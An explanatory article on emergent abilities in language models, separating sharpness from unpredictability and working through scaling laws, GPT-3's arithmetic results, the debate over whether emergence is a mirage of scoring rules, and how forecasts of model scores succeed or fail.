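# Sharpness and unpredictability as separate criteria for emergent abilities in language models

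## Where the two criteria come from

In research on large language models, an emergent ability is a skill that small models lack and larger models of the same design have. Researchers have used the label because an ability appears abruptly as models grow, or because nobody could have forecast it by studying smaller models. Writers on the subject have often conflated these two criteria, although they call for different evidence. A curve of scores is enough to show whether a change was abrupt, but showing whether it was predictable requires a forecast.

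The word "emergence" predates its use for language models. In the study of complex systems, it refers to wholes whose behavior is hard to work out from their parts. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, gives ant colonies and market prices as examples. It adds that everything a neural network can do is emergent in this sense, because programmers specify how the network learns but not what it learns. The narrower sense, tied to growth in model size, took hold around 2022. It depends on the contrast between how well a model predicts text in general and how well it does on a particular task.

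### Models, loss and scale

A language model assigns probabilities to text, which software splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). Given the tokens so far, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities the model gave to each of its tokens. To write, the system picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats.

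The model computes these probabilities with a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. Training runs the model over billions of tokens of existing text and adjusts the parameters step by step so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a common estimate of six FLOPs per parameter per token of training text. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs. Parameters, training data and compute are measures of a model's scale. Models that share a design and a training method and differ only in scale form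 a model family.

The usual measure of success in training is the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, averaged over a large body of text. A lower loss is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave each a probability of one tenth would have a loss of 2.30.

Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss falls with scale in a very regular way. When data is plentiful, the loss L of a model with N parameters follows a power law:

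L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. The formula gives a loss of 2.38 at one billion parameters and 1.99 at ten billion, so the probability a model typically gives to the right token rises from about 9% to about 14%. The larger of those models lies outside the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested. Such a formula, known as a scaling law, is attractive because it lets researchers use measurements of cheap models to forecast the loss of an expensive one. Similar laws hold for data and for compute, as long as no other ingredient is in short supply.

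A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Loss cannot keep falling along that line forever, because text is never perfectly predictable, so later versions of the law add a floor that loss approaches but does not cross: L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α), where C is compute, L∞ is the floor, and researchers fit A and α to the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the law as a local empirical model, because different experimental regimes can have different slopes. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it was still unclear why loss follows a power law at all, so predictions of loss relied on an observed regularity without a settled theory to explain it.

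Loss averages over every kind of text, so researchers measure particular skills with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers and a rule for scoring a model's outputs. MMLU, a widely used benchmark of that period, consists of exam questions in 57 subjects with four options each. Its chance level, the score expected from random guessing, is 25%. When the model has to write out a number instead of picking an option, the chance level is close to zero.

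These tests usually used few-shot prompting, which Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) made popular in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3. The tester puts some solved examples of the task (typically 10 to 100 in that paper) before an unsolved one, and the model continues the text. The model's parameters do not change, so it has to pick up the pattern from the examples.

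### Predictable loss, surprising tasks

In February 2022, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic made the contrast between loss and tasks the thesis of *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. They argued that reliable scaling laws make large models a safer investment and so speed up development, while the surprises make it hard to know what the resulting models will do in the world.

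"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" lists four distinguishing features of these models. General capability improves smoothly, in that loss falls predictably with scale and performance across many tasks tends to improve along with it. Performance on a single task, however, "can sometimes emerge quite unpredictably and abruptly at scale". Inputs are open-ended, so a skill may stay unknown until someone asks for it. Outputs are also open-ended, and are hard to predict even for a fixed model and prompt. The later dispute over emergence grew out of the remark about single tasks, which uses "unpredictably" and "abruptly" together as if they described one event.

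Ganguli and colleagues argued that performance on one task can jump while the average changes smoothly, because any one task is a tiny part of everything a model might write. They compared this to weather, where single days are harder to predict than seasonal averages. The comparison fits "unpredictably" better than "abruptly". Single days are hard to forecast because they scatter around the average, but scatter doesn't explain why a score would stay flat across several model sizes and then jump.

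They took their three examples from other groups' results. In the first, GPT-3 adds three-digit numbers. Brown and colleagues had set each of eight models the same 2,000 sums, with few-shot prompting, and had counted only exactly correct answers:

| Parameters | Correct sums |
|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.15% |
| 350 million | 0.45% |
| 760 million | 0.30% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.55% |
| 2.7 billion | 0.75% |
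| 6.7 billion | 0.90% |
| 13 billion | 8.40% |
| 175 billion | 80.4% |

Ganguli and colleagues summarized these results as accuracy below 1% for every model under 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The smallest model got three sums right and the largest about 1,600. The largest model seems to have been adding rather than reciting memorized answers. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for the test sums and found only 17 of them, and the model's wrong answers often looked like a failure to carry a 1. But arithmetic was not typical of GPT-3. They wrote that performance on most tasks rose fairly smoothly with size.

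The second example is MMLU. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) had tested Gopher, a family of six DeepMind models, on it in *Scaling Language Models*. The models below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, barely better than guessing, and the largest, with 280 billion, scored 60%. The next largest had 7.1 billion, which leaves a wide gap in the curve. GPT-3 showed a similar but smaller jump, to 43.9%.

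In September 2021, 73 people in a forecasting competition predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. Rae and colleagues reported 60.0% for Gopher in December 2021, between six and eighteen months before the forecasters expected that level. The forecasters were wrong, but by much less than if they had expected scores to stay near 25%. They had GPT-3's result available as well as the flat scores of small models.

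Ganguli and colleagues took their third example from *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021), which tested how well Google models of 244 million to 137 billion parameters could write short Python programs. Each model made 80 attempts at every problem, and the researchers ran each attempt against three test cases. Ganguli and colleagues reported that the share of attempts that worked rose from 6% to 13% when model size doubled from 68 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase.

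This is the weakest case. The jump is seven percentage points, and the largest model still failed on most attempts. Ganguli and colleagues also plotted the less regular of two scores that Austin and colleagues had calculated from the same attempts. The other score counted a problem as solved if any of the 80 attempts passed. It rose linearly with the logarithm of model size, to about 60%, and Austin and colleagues described it as scaling predictably.

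All three skills are harmless. The concern in the paper was that a harmful ability might likewise appear in a large model even though every small model the developer had tested lacked it.

### From "absent" to "unpredictable"

Later in 2022, Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* and gave the definition that most later work cites. Under that definition, an ability is emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but ...". They adapted the idea from the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, and it has its roots in "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson on how changes in quantity can produce changes in kind.

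Wei and colleagues plotted score against scale and looked for abilities where scores stayed near chance up to some threshold, then rose well above chance. They called this a phase transition, after the way matter changes state. For three-digit addition and subtraction in GPT-3, they put the threshold at 13 billion parameters, or about 2 × 10²² FLOPs. They thought the threshold for an ability could vary between models. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, Google's PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters, while GPT-3 stayed near chance with 175 billion. Better training data may have been part of the reason.

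Taken literally, the definition requires neither suddenness nor surprise, as CSET has pointed out. A professional basketball player has abilities that were not present at the age of five, but acquired them gradually. The idea of suddenness comes from the graphs that Wei and colleagues chose as examples. They present unpredictability as a consequence of the definition. After stating the definition, the abstract concludes: "Thus, emergent abilities cannot be predicted simply by extrapolating" from how well smaller models do. The introduction makes the same inference with "thus", and the discussion makes it with "hence".

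Written out as an argument, the step goes like this:

1. Every model below a certain size scores at chance level on the task.
2. Some larger model scores well above chance.
3. Anyone who extends the line of small-model scores will therefore expect chance level from the larger model, and be wrong.
4. So nobody can predict the larger model's score from smaller models.

The first three lines are hard to dispute. Extrapolating from flat scores predicts another flat score, and that prediction fails if the true score is higher. Because the abstract includes the word "simply", Wei and colleagues are committed only to this much there. But they also call emergent abilities an "unpredictable phenomenon" without qualification, which is the fourth line. That line follows only if a forecaster can use nothing but the flat scores of small models, a premise they never state.

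Their own paper contains evidence against that premise. On six BIG-Bench tasks with emergent abilities, Wei and colleagues measured the loss on the correct answer as well as the ordinary score. Among the small models, the loss improved while the score stayed near chance, so a forecaster who looked at their probabilities could have known they were getting better at the task. But Wei and colleagues reported that the loss did not let them predict the scale at which the ability would appear. Their result undermines the claim that small models offer no evidence, though it leaves open whether the evidence is good enough to forecast from.

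One case also supports their side. Word in Context is a benchmark of word meaning on which GPT-3 failed to beat chance at any size when given a single example. Brown and colleagues suspected the model's design or its training objective, and suggested training a model of similar size that processes text in both directions. PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without such a redesign, so more scale had been enough. The case shows that flat scores can mislead even well-informed people, but Brown and colleagues had made no numerical forecast, so it doesn't show how far off a careful prediction would have been.

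Wei and colleagues also used "unpredictable" more loosely, to mean that nobody knows the full range of tasks a model can perform. This sense is different because it concerns tasks that no one has thought to test.

### Two names and one test

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo gave the two ideas separate names in their 2023 paper *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They quoted the sentences from Wei and from Ganguli together and drew "two defining properties" from them. Sharpness meant that an ability goes "seemingly instantaneously from not present to present", and unpredictability meant that it does so "at seemingly unforeseeable model scales".

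"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" distinguishes sharpness from unpredictability but does not use the distinction in its argument. It challenges the claim that models undergo "sharp and unpredictable changes", and offers a single explanation for both properties, which is that the choice of scoring rule creates the appearance of such changes. When a different scoring rule gives a gentler curve for the same outputs, the paper describes the result as smooth, continuous and predictable, apparently assuming that predictability follows from the other two.

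This tests sharpness directly, because sharpness concerns the shape of the curve, but it tests unpredictability only indirectly. Schaeffer and colleagues did not use results from small models to predict a larger model's score and then check the prediction. CSET noted that researchers had devised the smoother scores only after the jumps were found, and that it was still unresolved whether anyone could have used them in advance.

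Testing for sharpness and unpredictability separately requires independent definitions. *Sharpness* is how much of the rise in a task score occurs within a small range of scale. *Unpredictability* is the failure of a forecasting method to predict a score at a larger scale, where the method, its evidence and the allowed error are all stated.

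## Sharpness, and how the scoring rule affects it

The transition width measures sharpness. It is the range of model sizes, in factors of ten, over which a score goes from 10% to 90% of its full rise. The full rise is the difference between the lowest and highest scores in the model family. If the score reaches 10% of that rise at model size N₁₀ and 90% at N₉₀, the width is log₁₀(N₉₀ / N₁₀). A smaller width means a sharper curve.

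For GPT-3's three-digit addition, the score rose from 0.15% in the smallest model to 80.4% in the largest. The 10% mark is therefore a score of 8.2% and the 90% mark a score of 72.4%. The score passed the first mark between 6.7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and the second between 13 billion and 175 billion, a range in which OpenAI tested no models. The width could therefore be from almost zero to 1.4 orders of magnitude. Drawing straight lines between the points gives a width of about 1.0.

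That width depends on two choices, the end point of the rise and the unit of scale. If a bigger GPT-3 had scored 100%, the 90% mark would lie beyond 175 billion parameters and the width would be larger. All the GPT-3 models trained on the same amount of text, so compute grew in proportion to parameters and the width is the same in both units. When a developer increases data in step with parameters, compute grows as the square of the number of parameters, so a width of one in parameters becomes two in compute.

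### Steep curves and true jumps

A curve is discontinuous at some scale if the score changes there by a fixed amount, however small the change in scale. Scores from a finite set of models can show a steep rise but cannot establish a discontinuity, because a smooth curve can always pass through the same points. Testing more sizes narrows the interval in which a jump could lie, but some interval always remains, so the scores can give only an upper limit on the transition width. Parameter counts are also whole numbers, so the strict definition barely applies to model size.

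How steep a curve looks also depends on its horizontal axis. Graphs of emergent abilities almost always use a logarithmic axis for scale, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples. The slope of a score s on such an axis is

ds / d(log₁₀ N) = 2.3 × N × ds/dN

so the same slope on an ordinary axis looks a hundred times steeper when the models are a hundred times larger. Suppose a score were simply proportional to the number of parameters and reached 80% at 175 billion. On an ordinary axis it would be a straight line. On a logarithmic axis it would be nearly flat, at 0.8% for 1.75 billion parameters and 8% for 17.5 billion, and then shoot up.

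GPT-3's addition scores are fairly close to that line. A score proportional to size that ended at 80.4% would be 0.6% at 1.3 billion parameters and 6.0% at 13 billion, and the measured scores were 0.55% and 8.4%. The exception is the 6.7-billion-parameter model, which scored 0.9% instead of 3.1%. Any score proportional to scale goes from 10% to 90% of its final value over a ninefold increase, which is a width of 0.95, so a curve can be fairly sharp by this measure even if it is a straight line on a linear axis. Measuring scale in multiples is still useful because developers increase compute by multiples, so the practical question is how much a score changes when the next model is three or ten times as large.

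The vertical axis is also a problem. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, points out that benchmark scores lack equal units, so a small step in score can be a large step in ability, or the reverse. Sharpness therefore describes a score under a given scoring rule, and the underlying ability may not have changed as abruptly.

### Other measures

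The research group Epoch AI fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the scores on each benchmark it follows, and treats a steep curve as a sign that models will soon reach the top of that benchmark. For a logistic curve 1 / (1 + e^(−b(x − x₀))), the distance between the 10% and 90% points is 4.4/b, so the slope parameter b and the transition width can each be calculated from the other. But Epoch's horizontal axis is an index of general capability built from many benchmarks, so its slopes don't translate directly into factors of ten in compute.

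BIG-Bench came with two measures of its own. Srivastava and colleagues, who published the benchmark in 2022, called them linearity and breakthroughness, and Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, restate the formulas. Both start from the range of the scores, which is the highest minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest score belongs to a smaller model than the lowest. Both then divide by a typical step between one model and the next larger one:

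linearity = signed range / √(mean of the squared steps)

breakthroughness = signed range / √(median of the squared steps)

A single large jump in a curve raises the mean a lot but barely changes the median, so the curve has low linearity and high breakthroughness. Schaeffer and colleagues adopted the breakthroughness formula and called it the emergence score.

Take five models that score 0, 0, 1, 8 and 80 percent. The steps are 0, 1, 7 and 72, and their squares are 0, 1, 49 and 5,184. The median of the squares is halfway between 1 and 49, or 25, and its root is 5. The range is 80, so the emergence score is 80/5 = 16. The mean of the squares is 1,308.5, its root is 36.2, and the linearity is 2.2. Other sets of five scores with the same range give these values:

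| Scores of five models, smallest first (%) | Linearity | Emergence score |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0, 0, 1, 8, 80 | 2.2 | 16 |
| 0, 72, 73, 80, 80 | 2.2 | 16 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1, 80 | 2.0 | 80 |
| 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 80 | 2.0 | 800 |

The third row has the same steps as the second in a different order, so a family that jumps at once and then levels off gets the same score as one that stays flat and then jumps. The last two rows have almost the same jump, but their emergence scores differ tenfold because the median step is only noise among the small models. If those models all scored exactly zero, the denominator would be zero and the emergence score would be undefined. The formula also leaves out the differences in scale between models, so the result depends on which sizes a developer trained (all eight GPT-3 models together have an emergence score of 321 on three-digit addition).

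Schaeffer and colleagues counted a case as emergent only if its emergence score exceeded 100, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025). Berti and colleagues call this cutoff too strict and suggest that scores between 20 and 100 might also qualify. But their example of an overlooked jump, 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent, scores 8.5, so it would fail the looser test too. With only four models, the emergence score can't easily distinguish a jump from ordinary growth.

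### How exact match reshapes a smooth curve

Schaeffer and colleagues built their case on a small mathematical model of how a scoring rule acts on a smoothly improving family. They assumed that the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters N:

L(N) = (N/c)^(−a)

where c and a are positive constants. The probability p of the right token follows from the loss:

p(N) = exp(−L(N))

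Now suppose the task has an answer of k tokens and the tester uses exact match, which gives 1 point if every token is right and 0 otherwise. If the chances of getting each token right are independent, the expected score is their product:

exact match = p(N)^k = exp(−k × (N/c)^(−a))

A gentler rule is edit distance, the number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. Its expected value is roughly k(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. For an answer of five tokens, the two rules compare like this:

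| Chance of each token being right | Loss per token | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 86% | 0.15 |

For a five-token answer, raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 70% adds 14 points of exact match, and raising it from 70% to 90% adds 42. The difference is greater for longer answers. With 20 tokens, a model that gets each token right 70% of the time scores 0.08%, which most tests would record as zero, and one that gets each token right 97% of the time scores 54%.

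Errors in real answers are not independent, since one mistake in a sum makes the next more likely. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this, and in an appendix they describe one step of the derivation as a very rough approximation, but they needed the derivation only for the general shape.

The formula has a consequence that is easy to miss. Multiplying the loss by k has the same effect as replacing c with a larger constant, so a longer answer slides the whole curve toward larger models and leaves its shape on a logarithmic axis unchanged. For a score that eventually climbs from 0 to 100%, the transition width is 1.34/a factors of ten, whatever the length of the answer. What exact match changes is the part of the curve that falls within the tested sizes. With a = 0.5, a five-token answer needs a model 25 times as large as a one-token answer does to reach the same score. A family whose smallest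 member already gets half its tokens right will show only the upper part of the curve under a per-token score, and will show the flat foot as well under exact match. (If p follows some other path, such as rising by equal amounts with each factor of ten, a long answer does narrow the transition.)

The width then depends on how fast the loss falls. With the exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found for text in general, the width would be nearly 18 orders of magnitude, which is too wide to call sharp. An exact-match curve can therefore be sharp only if the loss on that task's answers falls much faster than the average loss on text.

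GPT-3's addition scores allow a rough check, because taking the negative logarithm of an exact-match score undoes the multiplication. The results don't lie on a single power law, as they would if the formula held with one exponent. The exponent is about 0.08 between 125 million and 6.7 billion parameters, and about 0.94 between 6.7 billion and 175 billion. The first figure is imprecise, since those models got only between 3 and 18 sums right out of 2,000, and guessing could get about 0.1% right. Exact match still seems to explain why small models scored close to zero, but not why the rise then sped up. Wei and colleagues saw something similar in LaMDA, a family of Google models. On three BIG-Bench tasks with written answers, the loss had an "elbow" at about the model size where the ordinary score began to rise sharply. A power law with a break, of the kind Caballero and colleagues proposed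 in 2022, would produce such an elbow. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some emergent abilities may come from real breaks and others from the scoring rule.

### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

To test the model, Schaeffer and colleagues had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. They used the four sizes they had access to: 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. On answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy followed the familiar pattern of staying flat and then jumping as model size increased. When they scored the same answers by edit distance, performance improved steadily with size. As answers got longer, exact-match accuracy fell roughly geometrically and edit distance rose roughly in proportion to length, as the formulas predict.

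The outputs were the same, so the difference in shape must come from the scoring rule. This is strong evidence that the choice of rule can change whether an ability looks sharp. The evidence that the model family improved smoothly is weaker, because results from four models, with a 26-fold gap in size between the last two, can't show whether there was a jump. Berti and colleagues also see irregularities in the rescored curves, which the paper calls smooth.

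Their more basic complaint is that edit distance measures the wrong thing. The correct answer to 4237 + 5487 is 9724. A model that writes 2724 is only one edit away, but its answer is off by 7,000. A model that usually gets three out of four digits right is of little use as a calculator. The two sides disagree about which quantity should be called an "ability". Edit distance is a good measure of whether a model is getting closer to adding correctly, while exact match is a good measure of whether it does add correctly. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best scoring rule depends on what people care about, and say they know of no study on whether human judgments of models also have thresholds.

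Their second test kept exact match and enlarged the set of questions. A test of n questions can't register a success rate much below 1/n. If a model gets each of five tokens right 20% of the time, it will answer about one question in 3,000 correctly, and a test of 100 questions will almost certainly give it zero. With more questions, every model they tested scored above chance on both tasks. This bears directly on the definition by Wei and colleagues, in which small models must lack the ability: a low success rate is different from none. (Drawing many answers to each question is another way to detect such rates.)

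Enlarging the test has less bearing on sharpness. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the results on a logarithmic vertical axis, where going from 0.01% to 0.1% takes up as much space as going from 10% to 100%. Berti and colleagues object that the change of axis makes the curves look smooth even though the largest model still goes from under 10% to nearly 100%. They are right about the transition width, because the extra questions reveal slow improvement among small models before the jump but hardly change the width of the jump itself.

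Before this dispute began, Wei and colleagues had tried partial credit on three generative BIG-Bench tasks, in which the model writes out its answer. They applied every scoring rule the benchmark offered, including BLEU and ROUGE, which give credit for overlapping words. The jump remained under all of them, so they concluded that exact match could not fully explain it. But a rule that gives partial credit is not necessarily smooth. BLEU multiplies together the matches for single words, pairs, triples and runs of four words, so it gives zero to any answer without a matching run of four. In an example from Schaeffer and colleagues, a three-word answer identical to the reference scores 0 on BLEU. In their simulations, BLEU and ROUGE scores both fell sharply as the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%.

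Wei and colleagues also argued that scoring only the final answer doesn't explain why the quality of the intermediate steps in a multi-step problem should suddenly rise above chance. This objection is strongest for short steps. If a step is several tokens long, its success rate is also a product of several probabilities, so the same arithmetic applies to the step as to the whole answer.

### Multiple-choice tasks

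A better objection from Wei and colleagues is that many emergent abilities appear on classification tasks, such as MMLU and Word in Context. The model only picks an option in these tasks, so there is no long answer over which errors could compound.

Schaeffer and colleagues answer that multiple-choice grading has a threshold instead. The model gets 1 point if it gives the correct option a higher probability than any other, and 0 if it doesn't. If the correct one of four options has a probability of 24.7% and the other three have 25.1% each, the model scores 0. Moving one percentage point to the correct option raises the score to 1. On a single question, the score therefore jumps straight from 0 to 1 even if the probability of the correct option rises gradually.

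A benchmark averages many such steps, however, and they can occur at different scales. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on what tests can detect, explains that a test is sensitive over a narrow range of ability when its questions are similar in difficulty, and that mixing difficulties spreads the same sensitivity over a wider range. Threshold grading therefore makes the average rise steeply only when models cross the threshold on many questions at about the same scale. That could happen because the questions are alike, or because they all depend on one skill that the small models lack, such as answering with a letter.

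Schaeffer and colleagues went through the published BIG-Bench results to find out how often scoring rules were involved. At most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred scoring rules ever gave a high emergence score. They also checked a list of emergent cases that Wei and colleagues had compiled by hand. Only four rules appeared in it, and over 92% of the cases used exact match or multiple-choice grading. In *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Schaeffer calls rules of this type "very harsh judges".

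The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench used those two rules. If it had used them for nine tasks in ten, most emergent cases would fall under them even if scoring had no effect. The other rules offer some comparison, since BIG-Bench often scores one task in several ways and the jumps rarely appeared under the alternatives. Schaeffer and colleagues add that some jumps may be due to chance, since at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about 10 model families give tens of thousands of curves to look through.

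"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" could rescore one model family, LaMDA, directly because BIG-Bench had published its outputs. The paper selected tasks on which LaMDA jumped under multiple-choice grading, and the jumps disappeared when it used the Brier score instead. The Brier score takes the probability the model gave to each option, subtracts 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, squares the differences and adds them up. Lower is better, and there is no threshold.

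Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) dispute this result in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They compare two hypothetical models on four-option questions, where each option is correct equally often. The first model always puts all its probability on option A. It gets a Brier score of 0 when it is right, which is a quarter of the time, and 2 when it is wrong, so it averages 1.5. The second model gives every option 25% and scores 0.75. Neither has any information about the correct answers, but the second model's score is half the first's. A model can therefore improve from 1.5 to 0.75 just by no longer being overconfident, and only scores below 0.75 are evidence of knowledge.

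By their reading, Schaeffer and colleagues divided each Brier score by the number of options, which would make the score for guessing 0.25 with two options, 0.1875 with four and 0.16 with five. On that assumption, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing on any of the four tasks in the published graph, and the smooth curve mostly showed small models becoming less sure of wrong answers. Wei and colleagues found the same pattern in the loss. On three multiple-choice tasks, the average log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect options rose together as models grew, because larger models avoided extreme probabilities. The two diverged only at the scale where accuracy increased. A smooth alternative score is therefore useful only if it tracks the skill in question.

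### Producing jumps on purpose

If scoring rules can create sharpness, they should be able to do so where nobody has reported it. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on image models, for which they knew of no claims of sudden abilities. They started with small autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers and then rebuild it. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then defined a "reconstruction ability" as the share of test images with an error below a fixed cutoff. With a suitable cutoff, the ability appeared suddenly in larger networks.

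The other two families classified handwritten characters and digits, and their accuracy on single images rose gradually with size. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit only if the network classified every image in a group correctly, the curve stayed low and then climbed steeply, as it does with exact match on a long answer. For digits, testing fewer network sizes made the effect stronger.

These experiments show that a scoring rule alone can create an apparent jump. They can't establish that it caused any particular jump in a language model, and Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that it did. They write that their paper should not be taken to claim that large language models cannot have emergent abilities.

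### Thresholds under continuous scores

The most direct challenge came from Du and colleagues at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, and saved a copy about every 43 billion tokens. They tested the copies on 12 English and Chinese benchmarks and plotted the scores against training loss instead of size. On all 12 benchmarks, models with the same loss had about the same score, whatever their size. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, gave the same result.

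On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, then rose as it fell further. The four were MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Du and colleagues therefore proposed redefining an emergent ability as one that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have. In their formula, the score above chance is zero until the loss L falls below a threshold η, and then follows a function f(L) that increases as L falls. With a fixed amount of data, loss depends on model size N as L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, so the loss threshold corresponds to a size threshold at N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α).

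They then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous rules, the Brier score and the probability of the correct option, and the threshold stayed in the same place. Before the threshold, the Brier score improved but didn't get below 0.75, the value for a model that gives every option the same probability.

This is good evidence that threshold grading does not cause the flat stretch on those two exams, but it does not show that the rise is sharp. Du and colleagues write that scores climb gradually once the loss is below 2.2, and their formula does not require f to be steep. They found a corner in the curve, where a flat line starts to slope upward, which is compatible with a transition of any width.

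It is also unclear what the models learned at that point. Zhao and colleagues note that MMLU requires both subject knowledge and an answer in the required format, and they attribute the benchmark's jumps to the format. A model that hasn't learned to answer with a letter will do poorly under any score based on those letters, continuous or not, even if it knows the subject. This explanation doesn't fit GSM8K, whose answers are numbers. But Du and colleagues scored GSM8K only by exact match, so they didn't test whether its threshold persists under a continuous score.

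Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) found evidence for smoothness in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*. They tracked each model's accuracy during training on BIG-Bench tasks with high breakthroughness, whereas earlier comparisons had used only finished models. Accuracy fluctuated a lot but grew continuously as the models got better at predicting text. Xia and colleagues also scored BIG-Bench by the model's loss on the correct option and got smooth curves on almost every task. Du and colleagues reply that this is the wrong score for multiple choice, because the loss on the incorrect options also fell and the two losses diverged only late in training.

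Other groups have found abrupt changes in scores that don't use a threshold. Zhao and colleagues retrained 80 copies of a 500-million-parameter model that differed only in their random seeds, and the copies' losses on MMLU fell into separate clusters instead of spreading around one average. Berti and colleagues report that Gu and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies, and that memory for the biographies appeared abruptly at a certain model size even when measured by loss. However, they also report that Sun and Wang (2025) analyzed thousands of public models and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. That analysis pooled models from many developers, though, and if each model family jumps at a different size, the pooled curve will be gradual.

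### Forecasting a sharp curve from a smooth one

When a scoring rule turns a smooth curve into a sharp one through a known formula, anyone with the smooth curve can calculate the sharp one in advance.

Suppose the loss per token on a task with five-token answers is 0.69 in a small model and 0.35 in a model four times as large. Their exact-match scores are 3% and 18%. A forecaster who assumes that the loss keeps halving with every fourfold increase in size will expect a loss of 0.031 in a model 500 times the size of the first. That corresponds to a 97% chance of getting each token right and an exact-match score of 86%. The forecaster can predict this before most of the rise in the score, and the steepness of the exact-match curve doesn't make the prediction harder. But the prediction depends on the loss continuing on its path, and an elbow like the one in LaMDA's results would break that assumption.

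The computer scientist Boaz Barak gives an analogy in Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023). The height an athlete can jump increases steadily with training, but the chance of clearing a one-meter hurdle rises sharply at some point. A coach who measures the height can anticipate the success. Barak nevertheless rejects the conclusion that all emergent abilities are a mirage, because many real tasks are like the hurdle. For example, a long chain of reasoning succeeds only if every step is correct.

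His second argument is about forecasting. To use the smooth curve, the coach has to know that height is what matters. Nobody may know how to break a complex task into simpler parts that improve predictably, especially before a model has solved it. Developers could then predict a new model's loss exactly and still not know which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute could not. Tianshi Li of Northeastern University similarly told Quanta Magazine (2024) that Schaeffer and colleagues do not explain how to predict which scores will jump, or when, so the abilities remain unpredictable in that sense.

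## Unpredictability as a failed forecast

An ability is unpredictable only relative to some attempt at predicting it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) takes a step toward this view by defining predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate chosen indicators of how AI systems perform, in a context that may be as narrow as one user's query. To get a yes-or-no verdict on a language model's ability, a forecaster has to fix six things:

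- the score in question, which means a task, a scoring rule and a model
- the evidence, such as the scores of smaller models
- the method that turns the evidence into a forecast
- the horizon, or how many times more compute the model uses than the largest one in the evidence
- the error the forecaster will tolerate
- the date, which restricts the evidence and the method to what people had at the time

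A method's forecast ŝ of the true score s fails when |ŝ − s| > ε, where ε is the tolerated error. The score is then unpredictable by that method, given the evidence it used and the date of the forecast.

GPT-3's results on three-digit addition show that a forecast's success can depend on its horizon and its error tolerance. Suppose a forecaster knows the exact-match scores of the models up to 6.7 billion parameters, the largest of which scored 0.9%. The forecaster expects larger models to score the same and tolerates an error of 10 points. The 13-billion-parameter model, at a horizon of 1.9, scored 8.4%, so the forecast succeeds. The largest GPT-3 model, at a horizon of 26, scored 80.4%, so the forecast misses by 79.5 points and fails. With a tolerance of 5 points, it would also fail at the shorter horizon.

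A fair test requires the forecaster to choose a method before seeing the result, because it is easy to find one that works in hindsight. For example, assuming that scores grow in proportion to model size, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's score of 0.55% gives a forecast of 74% for the largest GPT-3, within 10 percentage points of its actual score. Starting from the 6.7-billion-parameter model, the same assumption gives 24%. Nobody in 2020 had a good reason to start from the smaller model, so the accuracy of the 74% forecast is luck.

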